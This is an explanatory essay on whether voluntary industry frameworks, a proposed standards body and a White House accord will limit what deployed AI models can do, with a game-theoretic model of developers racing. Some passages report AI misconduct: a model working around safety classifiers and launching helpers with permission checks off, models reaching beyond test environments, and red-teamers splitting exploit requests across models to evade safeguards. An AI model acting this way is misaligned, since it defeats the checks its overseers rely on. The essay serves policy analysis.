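# Whether voluntary industry frameworks will set the capability limits of deployed AI models

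## What a capability limit is and who can impose one

A capability limit is any restriction that keeps what users can do with a model below what the model is able to do. Companies that build the most advanced AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, first train a model, which is a large neural network that learns from text, code and other data. They then decide in what form to release it, including who may use it, for what, and which requests to block. A developer can now have a model that easily breaks into software while offering the public a version that will not. A company may set a limit alone or in agreement with its competitors, a government may set one by law, or one may result from a shortage of chips.

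### Trained and deployed capability

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the release, the two share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a network behaves. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, only to people and organisations it has vetted.

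The word "capability" is often used for two things. *Trained capability* is what a model can do when testers run it without the restrictions its developer places on users. *Deployed capability* is what a given group of users can get the released model to do.

One of Anthropic's tests shows how far apart they can be. Anthropic took 50 categories of crash that an earlier model had found in Firefox 147 and asked Mythos 5.1 to turn each into a working attack, with five attempts per category. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts (98%). The test left out the browser's outer defences, so a success was not a complete attack on somebody's computer.

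Anthropic published no such figure for Fable 5.1 because the model's safeguards redirect the public's requests for exploits (code that turns a software flaw into an attack) to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic ran the Firefox test on Opus 4.8 earlier in the year, that model built full exploits 8.8% of the time with its safeguards off and never with them on. So the trained figure is 98%, and the deployed figure for the public is between zero and 8.8%, probably close to zero.

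The gap nearly closes in ordinary programming. Fable 5.1 scores 55.8% on a coding test called Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9%, according to the results that accompany Anthropic's launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of that difference may come from tasks that the safeguards rerouted to other models. A model's capability limit therefore depends on the subject and the group of users.

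Neither quantity is fixed. A published figure for trained capability reflects one way of prompting the model. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and counts how many of 16 steps towards a full attack a model completes. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 steps. The average rose to 12.61 when the testing software told the model to keep going each time it stopped early.

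What a deployed model can do also depends on how hard users push it. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 produce attacks and never got a complete one from that model alone. In four sessions, though, its testers got a working exploit by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and having a second, less capable model supply the dangerous parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well without Fable's help. That may be right, but the testers' result does mean that what users can get from a model depends partly on what else they can use.

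### Four ways of limiting deployment

The bluntest option is to withhold the model. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Mythos Preview, the first of the Mythos line. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* that the company gave it only to about 150 organisations in April 2026. A developer can also keep a model entirely to itself, but its own use of the model, called *internal deployment*, still carries risks. While Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5.1, the company recorded cases, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, where the model worked around safety classifiers or launched helper programs with permission checks switched off.

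*Tiered access* means releasing the same model with fewer restrictions to vetted users than to the public. Anthropic has one such programme for defensive security work and another for the life sciences. The life sciences programme already gives users access to Mythos 5.1, while the security programme covers only less capable models for now. Anthropic developed the life sciences programme with the US government, and so far only some US organisations have access to Mythos 5.1. A user's tier can therefore depend on nationality as well as trustworthiness.

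A third approach leaves the model open to everyone and blocks particular requests. Developers do this partly by training the model to refuse, and partly with misuse classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor the model's traffic. Refusals alone miss a small share of harmful requests. When Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 clearly harmful requests without standing instructions, the model gave a harmless answer 94.67% of the time. On Anthropic's own website, where such instructions accompany every conversation, the figure was 99.53%. The cyber classifiers work in two steps. A low-compute detector checks the model's internal activity on every request and flags anything that appears related to cybersecurity. A second language model then helps determine whether to block it.

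Which requests a developer blocks is a policy choice. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk uses such as writing exploits, and ordinary dual uses such as looking for flaws in software. It blocked the first two groups by default and allowed the third. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real software, Opus 4.8 solved 78.8% without safeguards and 1.0% with them.

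Finally, a developer can delay a release. The public had to wait from April until June 2026 for a Mythos-class model, Fable 5. Outsiders cannot easily tell a delay from a decision to withhold until they see whether a release follows.

These methods substitute for one another. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model safely and quickly. The safeguards would catch some harmless requests, and they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Accepting less precise classifiers let Anthropic release the model earlier. By September, Anthropic had allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, and it expected programmers to have about 60% fewer interruptions per session.

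Some limits are hidden from the people they affect, and some serve purposes beyond safety. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Fable 5 also had a covert measure that made the model less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a competing frontier system.

All of this assumes that the model stays on its developer's servers. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model*, and the developer cannot restrict them after release. A classifier running in Anthropic's data centre, for example, has no effect on a copy running elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to decide before publication whether to withhold it, delay it, or accept that deployed capability will approach trained capability for anyone with the hardware to run it.

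### Who sets the limit, and when it binds

In the simplest case, one company sets the limit. A *consensus framework* is a standard or commitment that several developers share, with or without a government partner, and that no law requires. Such a rule may become *de facto regulation*, a private rule that developers cannot ignore in practice, perhaps because customers, insurers or governments expect it. Governments can also impose limits by law. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes US federal policy as mostly voluntary so far, while California, New York and Illinois have begun to place legal duties on developers.

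Several of these restrictions can apply to one model at once, but usually only one determines what is released. A *binding limit* is a restriction whose removal would change what is released if everything else stayed in place.

Imagine a model that scores 90 out of 100 on some agreed test of writing exploits. Its developer has promised not to release anything to the public above 60. An industry standard sets the maximum at 70, and a law sets it at 80. The developer is also short of chips, so it can only afford to offer the public a setting in which the model thinks briefly before answering, and in that setting it scores 50. The public gets a model that scores 50. In symbols, if *T* is trained capability and *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the maximum scores that the various restrictions permit, deployed capability is

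*D* = min(*T*, *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ).

Taking away one restriction at a time gives the following.

| Restriction | Highest score it permits | Public release without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of chips | 50 | 60 |
| Company threshold | 60 | 50 |
| Industry standard | 70 | 50 |
| Legal rule | 80 | 50 |

Only the shortage currently limits the release. If the developer buys more chips, the release rises to 60 and the company's own threshold becomes the binding limit. Removing the industry standard would have no effect, even though the developer fully complies with it and could truthfully tell a journalist so.

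The test is harder to apply when restrictions overlap or influence each other. Suppose the company copied its threshold from the industry standard, so that both stand at 60, and chips are plentiful. Removing either one leaves the other holding the release at 60, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither binds. The test has to remove both together. Restrictions can also influence each other. A company may have chosen 60 only because it expected its competitors to do the same, and without the shared standard it would have chosen 85. Removing the standard then has to include removing whatever depends on it. A shared standard can therefore matter a great deal even if it never appears to be the tightest rule.

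A single release can also be subject to different kinds of limits. When Fable 5 came out, classifiers restricted what users could do in cybersecurity, while computing capacity limited access under subscription plans. Paid subscribers could use the model at no extra cost until 22 June, after which they needed usage credits. iTnews reported that Anthropic said it would restore the model to its subscription plans once it had enough capacity. More chips would have widened access under those plans but would not have loosened the restrictions on writing exploits.

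### What a safety framework contains

Most voluntary limits take the form of a *safety framework*, a developer's published policy that ties capability thresholds to safeguards and release decisions. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), AGORA's archived copy of promises companies made at the summit, contains the fullest shared description of what belongs in a safety framework.

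Under that text, a company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explains how it chose them. It describes the safeguards that would keep risk below those thresholds, including security for unreleased weights, and the steps it will take if a model reaches a threshold. If safeguards cannot keep risk below the thresholds, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". For accountability, it also assigns responsibility and resources internally, reports publicly on how it applies the framework, and explains what part outsiders play in checking it.

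The Seoul text lets companies define a threshold by the model's abilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The threshold need not be a test score, but it must be possible to assess whether a model has crossed it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets two thresholds for chemistry and biology. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts probe the model for dangerous help, ran automated tests, and held an exercise in which biologists with doctorates worked alongside AI specialists. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so it applied the biological safeguards it already used on Fable 5. It made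 the same finding for Claude Opus 5 and again carried over an existing set of protections, which it calls ASL-3.

The company tests the model, judges what the results mean, applies safeguards and then releases it. Much depends on that judgement. Anthropic says it holds its view on CB-2 with some uncertainty, and no single test score settles the matter. A different company with the same results and the same wording could have decided otherwise.

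### Shared commitments from 2023 to 2025

The first large consensus framework was a set of voluntary commitments from seven companies, which the Biden administration announced on 21 July 2023. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) presents the commitments as promises the companies were making immediately, without waiting for legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's summary, counts eight obligations. The one most closely related to release decisions was to red-team systems, meaning that testers attack them to find weaknesses, in areas including biology and cybersecurity.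 Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that where these commitments mentioned particular systems, they covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so they excluded every model already on the market. They also required companies to test their models but didn't specify a result that would stop a release. A company could therefore publish alarming results and release the model anyway without breaking its commitment to test.

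Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the joint announcement, lists its tasks as advancing safety research and technical evaluations and building a public library to support best practices and standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) adds sharing information among companies and policymakers. These are the tasks of a research and standards group. A *self-regulatory organisation*, by contrast, is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, often under government supervision.

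The idea of a stopping point first appeared in the shared texts at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France and Naver from South Korea. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit with South Korea, announced that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, if it had not already done so. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

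The signatories, however, agreed only on a procedure. Each company was to set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and could change its approach later if it publicly explained why. Two companies could therefore set very different thresholds and both honour the Seoul text. Governments seem to have seen this gap, because the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds. That agreement left companies free to use their own thresholds in the meantime.

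### Existence, compliance and effect

People who argue about voluntary frameworks often answer different questions without realising it. One question is whether a framework exists, which anyone can check by looking for the document. Having a framework is weaker evidence of a developer's goodwill than it was in 2024 because, as Tam notes, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026.

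Whether a company follows its framework is harder to establish, because the company holds most of the relevant information. Outside testers provide only limited help. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, along with benchmark results and answers that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic published METR's findings in full, including a note that METR's work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

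The binding test is whether the framework changes what a company releases, and a perfect record of compliance does not show that it does. A developer that sets its threshold far above anything it can build will always comply, but the framework will never restrict a release. A company can also restrict a model that its framework would have let through, as Anthropic seems to have done with the cybersecurity limits on Fable 5.1. A second Anthropic policy, written to meet the company's legal obligations in California and the European Union, divides cyber risk into two tiers, and Anthropic placed the model in the lower one. Anthropic nonetheless wrote that, given the model's strong performance, the company had "chosen to deploy additional mitigations". If Anthropic had deleted the upper tier from its policy the day before the launch, it would probably have released the same product.

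## The case that shared industry standards will set the limit

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs Google DeepMind, thinks separate promises from AI developers are not enough. In July 2026 he proposed an industry-funded body to test the most advanced models before release, which could eventually keep a model off the American market. His plan is the most developed version of the view that shared standards will set the capability limit. Developers would cooperate voluntarily at first, but once the tests were trusted, no serious company could release a model without passing them.

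### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis starts from the race between companies and between countries. He argues that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, is probably only a few years away. He thinks researchers can solve the technical risks if they have enough time, but the race currently leaves them too little.

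Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis would start with a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. AI companies would provide most of the new body's money, because it would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large tests. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wants a board with a majority of independent members that includes Turing Award winners and people from industry, government and the open-source community.

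The body would pick a set of benchmarks and a qualifying score. Any model that reached the score, including an open-weight one, would count as "frontier-class" wherever it came from. Models below the score, including those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

Developers of frontier-class models would voluntarily submit each new one for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would measure its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. They would also look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards, and check that people can read the model's reasoning. The body would revise its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first. The labs would help with the early versions, but Hassabis wants the body eventually to write its own tests and keep them from the labs, since a company that knows the questions can train a model to answer them.

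Once the tests were shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them to be deployed in the US market. Hassabis writes that this "could quickly follow" but gives no date. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the labs.

Most of this would limit deployed capability. A model that is very good at breaking into software might still pass if its safeguards kept the public from using that skill. Only the coordinated slowdown would directly limit trained capability. Hassabis's framework also sets a score that brings a model into the review, but no score or other result that would make it fail.

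In the voluntary stage, failing the test would have no fixed consequence. A lab could read a bad report on day 29 and release the model on day 30. Once a pass becomes compulsory, the government would enforce the result of a test that industry money and expertise had shaped. The purpose of proceeding in stages seems to be to let technical people find out what a good test looks like before anyone writes it into a rule.

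TechCentral reports that within a day the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed the idea, although Elon Musk of xAI only called it "a good starting point for discussions". Musk's support was notable because xAI was the only major frontier lab outside the Frontier Model Forum. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with the direction but wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

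Three specialists, two of them former senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and the US standards institute NIST, were more worried about the details. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they compare a testing body that depends on the labs' money to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They would let the industry pay for shared testing equipment, but would use only money from neutral sources to fund the people who define "safe". They also want the testing body to have guaranteed access to models, because otherwise it could evaluate only what a lab chose to show it. Hassabis's independent board would help with the funding problem, but his proposed voluntary stage would not guarantee access.

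### From a federal plan to a private one

For a few weeks the US government looked ready to take part. Three days after Hassabis published his framework, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Officials drafted an executive order. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the order stalled because it lacked enough support inside the Trump administration.

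*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the same events, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new oversight. It reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. If that is accurate, the administration asked for industry standards but declined for now to back them.

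On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

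SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. If it defined what the Seoul commitments require, it could narrow each company's freedom to choose its own thresholds.

In September, the working group also had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already does some testing. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources. The group had not set membership rules either, and 李 reports that it expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of evaluations. Meta's models could come under SAFA's standards later if they reached the relevant threshold.

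The companies had not settled on a leader either. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. Krishnan had earlier told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves American medicines.

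The largest gap is enforcement. Stan notes that the reports do not describe what SAFA could do to a company that ignored it. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and US law requires most of them to belong. SAFA would start without such a law, so a lab that disliked a finding could presumably leave. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, put a similar objection to the industry in July, arguing that international standards bodies in banking and finance worked because countries and banks that ignored them faced real consequences.

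Some competitors worry instead that SAFA would have too much power over them. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Both objections could be right, since a standard might be too weak to restrain the companies that wrote it and still burden a smaller company that had no say in it.

By early December 2026 there was no confirmed report that SAFA had opened. The companies' own target had not yet passed.

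### The White House accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. So Meta's Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang signed the accord after opposing the federal plan.

The two-page accord contains four undertakings. A company will operate internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems they were not meant to enter. An internal team will check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess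 the controls. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company deals with the problems.

None of the four specifies a capability level, so the accord has the same gap as the testing promises of 2023. Suppose a company trains a model as good at writing exploits as Mythos 5.1. The company complies with the accord whether it sells the model to everyone or withholds it, as long as its controls record the model's ability, the internal team and the auditor confirm that the controls work, and the board committee reads the reports. The committee might decide that such a model is a problem that needs fixing, but the accord leaves that judgement to the company.

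The accord is also voluntary. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Its voluntary status does not settle whether a court or regulator could hold a company to such a public promise.

The accord could still lead to a common limit, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set when they met administration officials on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls, and it will aim to have its board committee meet to review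 compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check than most voluntary commitments. Anyone can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. The minimum standards are the most likely place for a capability level to appear, but they concern how a company monitors its models. The White House statement also does not require the six companies to adopt the same standards.

### What government testers may ask for

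The US government has its own capability threshold. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to cooperate voluntarily with a government assessment of their models' cyber abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the procedure. A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark, and a model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model's first release, which goes to "trusted partners" such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

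Crossing the threshold leads to a request to see the model but doesn't automatically lead to a ban, and a developer can decline to take part. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists criticises this arrangement because no outsider would catch a mistake. The order also has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

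Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the order's deadline of 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, and discussed it with leading developers three days later. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that day that officials had no plans to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers objected. Without knowing the details, a company that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to opt in.

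The best available description of the terms comes from a personal website, so it deserves some caution. Goryachev writes that participating companies accept requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk in return for protection of their intellectual property.

The framework's thresholds are secret because a public list of the cyber skills that alarm the NSA would help attackers. But the secrecy makes the framework poorly suited to serve as de facto regulation. Insurers can't write a threshold into a policy, and customers can't ask a supplier to meet it, if they don't know what it is.

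Government institutes, such as CAISI in the US and the AI Security Institute in the UK, also test models under looser arrangements. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies generally grant outside evaluators access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. These arrangements give a government information before the public gets a model, but they don't oblige the developer to act on it.

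A developer may act on a voluntary test if it expects worse treatment otherwise. OpenAI initially restricted its GPT-5.6 model to partners that the government had vetted, then released it publicly in July after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. Axios reported that OpenAI agreed because it hoped to avoid what had just happened to Anthropic, whose newest models the government had frozen with an export-control order. A voluntary test can therefore strongly influence a developer, but in this case the pressure came from the government's separate legal power to control exports.

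### Declarations from Paris and Dumfries House

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed in November 2026. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, follow common technical standards and shut down systems that go badly wrong. That last promise goes further than the accord, but it applies only after a system has gone badly wrong. Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments had not signed.

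On 4 December King Charles hosted the launch of the Dumfries House Principles on AI at Buckingham Palace. Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had contributed to them. The Associated Press reports that there are ten principles, including that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans must always control it. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that people are to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. The principles also call for "prudence at the frontier", but the Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran the discussions, says in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that they don't aim to prescribe a regulatory system. They may influence what companies feel able to defend in public, but engineers will not be able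 to use them to determine which model to hold back.

### Why companies might comply anyway

None of these texts forces a company to withhold a model. The argument that they will set the limit assumes that other pressures will leave companies little choice but to follow a shared standard, and some of those pressures already exist.

An agreement is easier to reach, and to watch, when few companies have to keep it. Six signed the White House accord, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. A small number also changes what each company has to lose. Imagine that releasing a model with looser safeguards would earn its developer an extra $300 million, but would raise the chance of a disaster by two percentage points. The disaster would cost the industry $100 billion in lost business, which all developers share equally. The expected loss is

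0.02 × $100 billion = $2 billion.

If four developers share the $2 billion loss equally, each bears $500 million, so even a company that cares only about its own profit would decide against the release. With twenty developers, each bears $100 million and the release is profitable for the company making it, though the industry as a whole still loses far more than that company gains. A shared standard would be useful in this second case, provided each company expected the others to follow it. The figures are invented and leave out harm to people outside the industry, but the reasoning explains why people trust an agreement among a handful of labs more than one among hundreds.

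Only a few developers are at the frontier today, though that may not last. TechCentral describes the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu as closing in on frontier-class abilities, and Zhipu's founder favours broad access over technological barriers. Hassabis himself told Axios in July that open-source models could have today's dangerous cyber abilities, and much worse biological and nuclear ones, within 18 months. If he is right, a standards body that opens in early 2027 will have about a year before some of the models it most needs to test are openly released and can no longer be withdrawn.

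Fear of an incident has also changed what companies promise. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed cases in which their models had reached beyond test environments, and the accord they then signed has a passage on models that enter systems in unintended ways. It is harder to show that those promises have changed a release, and unclear which kind of incident companies fear most. The industry rallied behind Hassabis's plan barely a month after the government shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, and a company that mainly fears another shutdown might lose interest in the standard if the threat went away.

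Amodei's "race to the top" offers a more hopeful mechanism. One company adopts a good safety practice, customers and employees reward it, and competitors copy the practice so as not to look worse. This mechanism got a small test in September 2026. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on the 12th, Amodei argued that the industry should slow down and proposed a three-part plan. Anthropic committed on its own to the first part, giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company, a large step up from the ten business days METR had with Mythos 5.1. The other two parts, industry coordination on the pace of progress and cooperation between countries, need others to agree.

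The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. One leading lab's promise therefore drew the same promise from its main competitor. But OpenAI only matched a promise to allow outside scrutiny, which is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a product. Hassabis and Musk also backed the essay, but ETV Bharat did not report a similar commitment from either. Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination and said each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

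Companies have also delayed their own models for safety reasons. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that had not met safety standards. These pauses are better evidence of restraint than any pledge, but they are weak evidence for shared limits because each company made the decision itself and no common threshold existed to trigger it. Both leaders were also using the pauses to argue for stricter rules, which suggests they don't expect a race to the top on safety to be enough.

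The idea that concern for reputation will lead companies to accept shared standards is mostly a prediction so far. Hassabis expects companies to want the "frontier" label and to accept testing to get it, since being tested shows that a lab matters. He may be right about a young company looking for investors. But Meta already has size and users, and it signed the accord while refusing closer coordination and staying out of the Paris call. This may show that public pressure can get even a reluctant company to take part, or only that Meta signed the text that asked the least of it. I can't see how to tell which is right from the public record.

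Customers and insurers could make a voluntary standard a condition of doing business. There is some evidence of demand. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that buyers, investors and insurers increasingly want third-party evidence that AI products work and that their risks are being managed. It cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. The British Standards Institution, which quotes the survey, sells such validation.

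These customers mostly want to know whether a product is reliable. The institution's new test for language models covers things like correct answers, factual consistency and toxic language in a finished application such as a chatbot. A bank that buys the chatbot has good reason to care about all of these, but much less reason to ask whether the underlying model could write an exploit for somebody else. No insurer in these reports makes cover depend on a maximum level of capability.

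Auditors are the most plausible way to close that gap. The accord commits six companies to each hiring an auditor, but doesn't define what the auditor should count as a failure. SAFA plans to certify auditors and write standards for testing. If it did both, and its standards included a capability threshold, customers, insurers and governments could all come to expect a clean audit, and a lab would find it expensive to go without one. The signatories have until 31 December 2026 to hire their auditors, and SAFA has not yet opened.

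## The case that competition will undo voluntary limits

A company that withholds a model gives its competitors a chance to sell a similar one. People who doubt voluntary limits argue that each developer therefore gains by releasing what the others hold back, so restraint lasts only while the others can see a breach and punish it. They expect SAFA and the White House accord to last only until members stand to lose a lot of business by holding back.

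Competition could undo voluntary limits even if no company is reckless. A developer may prefer a careful industry and still release a dangerous model because it expects a competitor to release one first.

### A race between two developers

Suppose developers A and B have each trained a model that can write exploits. Every few months, each decides whether to release that ability to the public or hold it back. The table gives their payoffs in invented units that combine profit and market position.

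| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| A releases | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to release a model that exceeds a voluntary limit or hold it back. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 10 by releasing and 8 by holding back. If B releases, A gets 5 by releasing and 3 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true of B. So both release and get 5 each, although each would have got 8 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

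Real developers face the choice again with every new model, so each can base its restraint on what the other has done. Suppose both hold back until one of them releases, and from then on both release forever. Whether this threat deters a developer depends on how much it values future payoffs. The *discount factor*, δ, is how much one unit of payoff next period is worth today. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now. A company has a low δ if it badly needs money now, or if it thinks the race may end before the next period.

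Holding back forever is worth

8 + 8δ + 8δ² + … = 8/(1 − δ).

A developer that breaks the agreement gets 10 once and 5 in every later period, which is worth

10 + 5δ/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good if 8/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 8 ≥ 10 − 5δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = 0.4.

That is not a demanding condition. A developer that valued next period's profits at only half of today's would still keep the agreement.

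The calculation assumes that B sees the breach by the end of the period in which it happens. If A can release unseen for *k* periods, it gets 10 in each of them before its payoff drops to 5. The condition becomes 8 ≥ 10 − 5δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 0.4. With four periods,

δ ≥ 0.4^(1/4) ≈ 0.80.

A company with a discount factor of 0.7 would keep an agreement if breaches were detected immediately, but break it if detection took four periods.

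A company can't release a model to the public in secret, but it can quietly loosen a classifier, admit more customers to a vetted tier, or use a model internally more than it promised. An agreement on whether to release a model is therefore easier to police than one on how strong its safeguards should be. Outside evaluators with employee-level access, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, could detect breaches sooner. If they cut the detection time from four periods to one, the required discount factor would fall from 0.80 back to 0.4. Faster detection is probably the best argument for a body like SAFA, even if it never fines anyone.

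Releasing forever is also a drastic punishment, and developers might prefer to forgive. If both released for one period after a breach and then returned to the agreement, the offender would gain 2 and lose 3 a period later. The threat would then deter a breach only if 3δ ≥ 2, which requires a δ of at least about 0.67. Even very patient developers may fail to cooperate, because if each expects the other to release, neither gains by holding back alone.

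### What the model leaves out

The developers in the example either release an ability or withhold it, but real developers can sell most of a model's abilities while blocking the dangerous ones, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1. Partial release means they give up less when they show restraint. If it raised the payoff for joint restraint from 8 to 9, the required discount factor would fall to (10 − 9)/(10 − 5) = 0.2. But breaches may take longer to detect, because it is harder for competitors to compare two sets of classifiers than to notice that a model has gone on sale.

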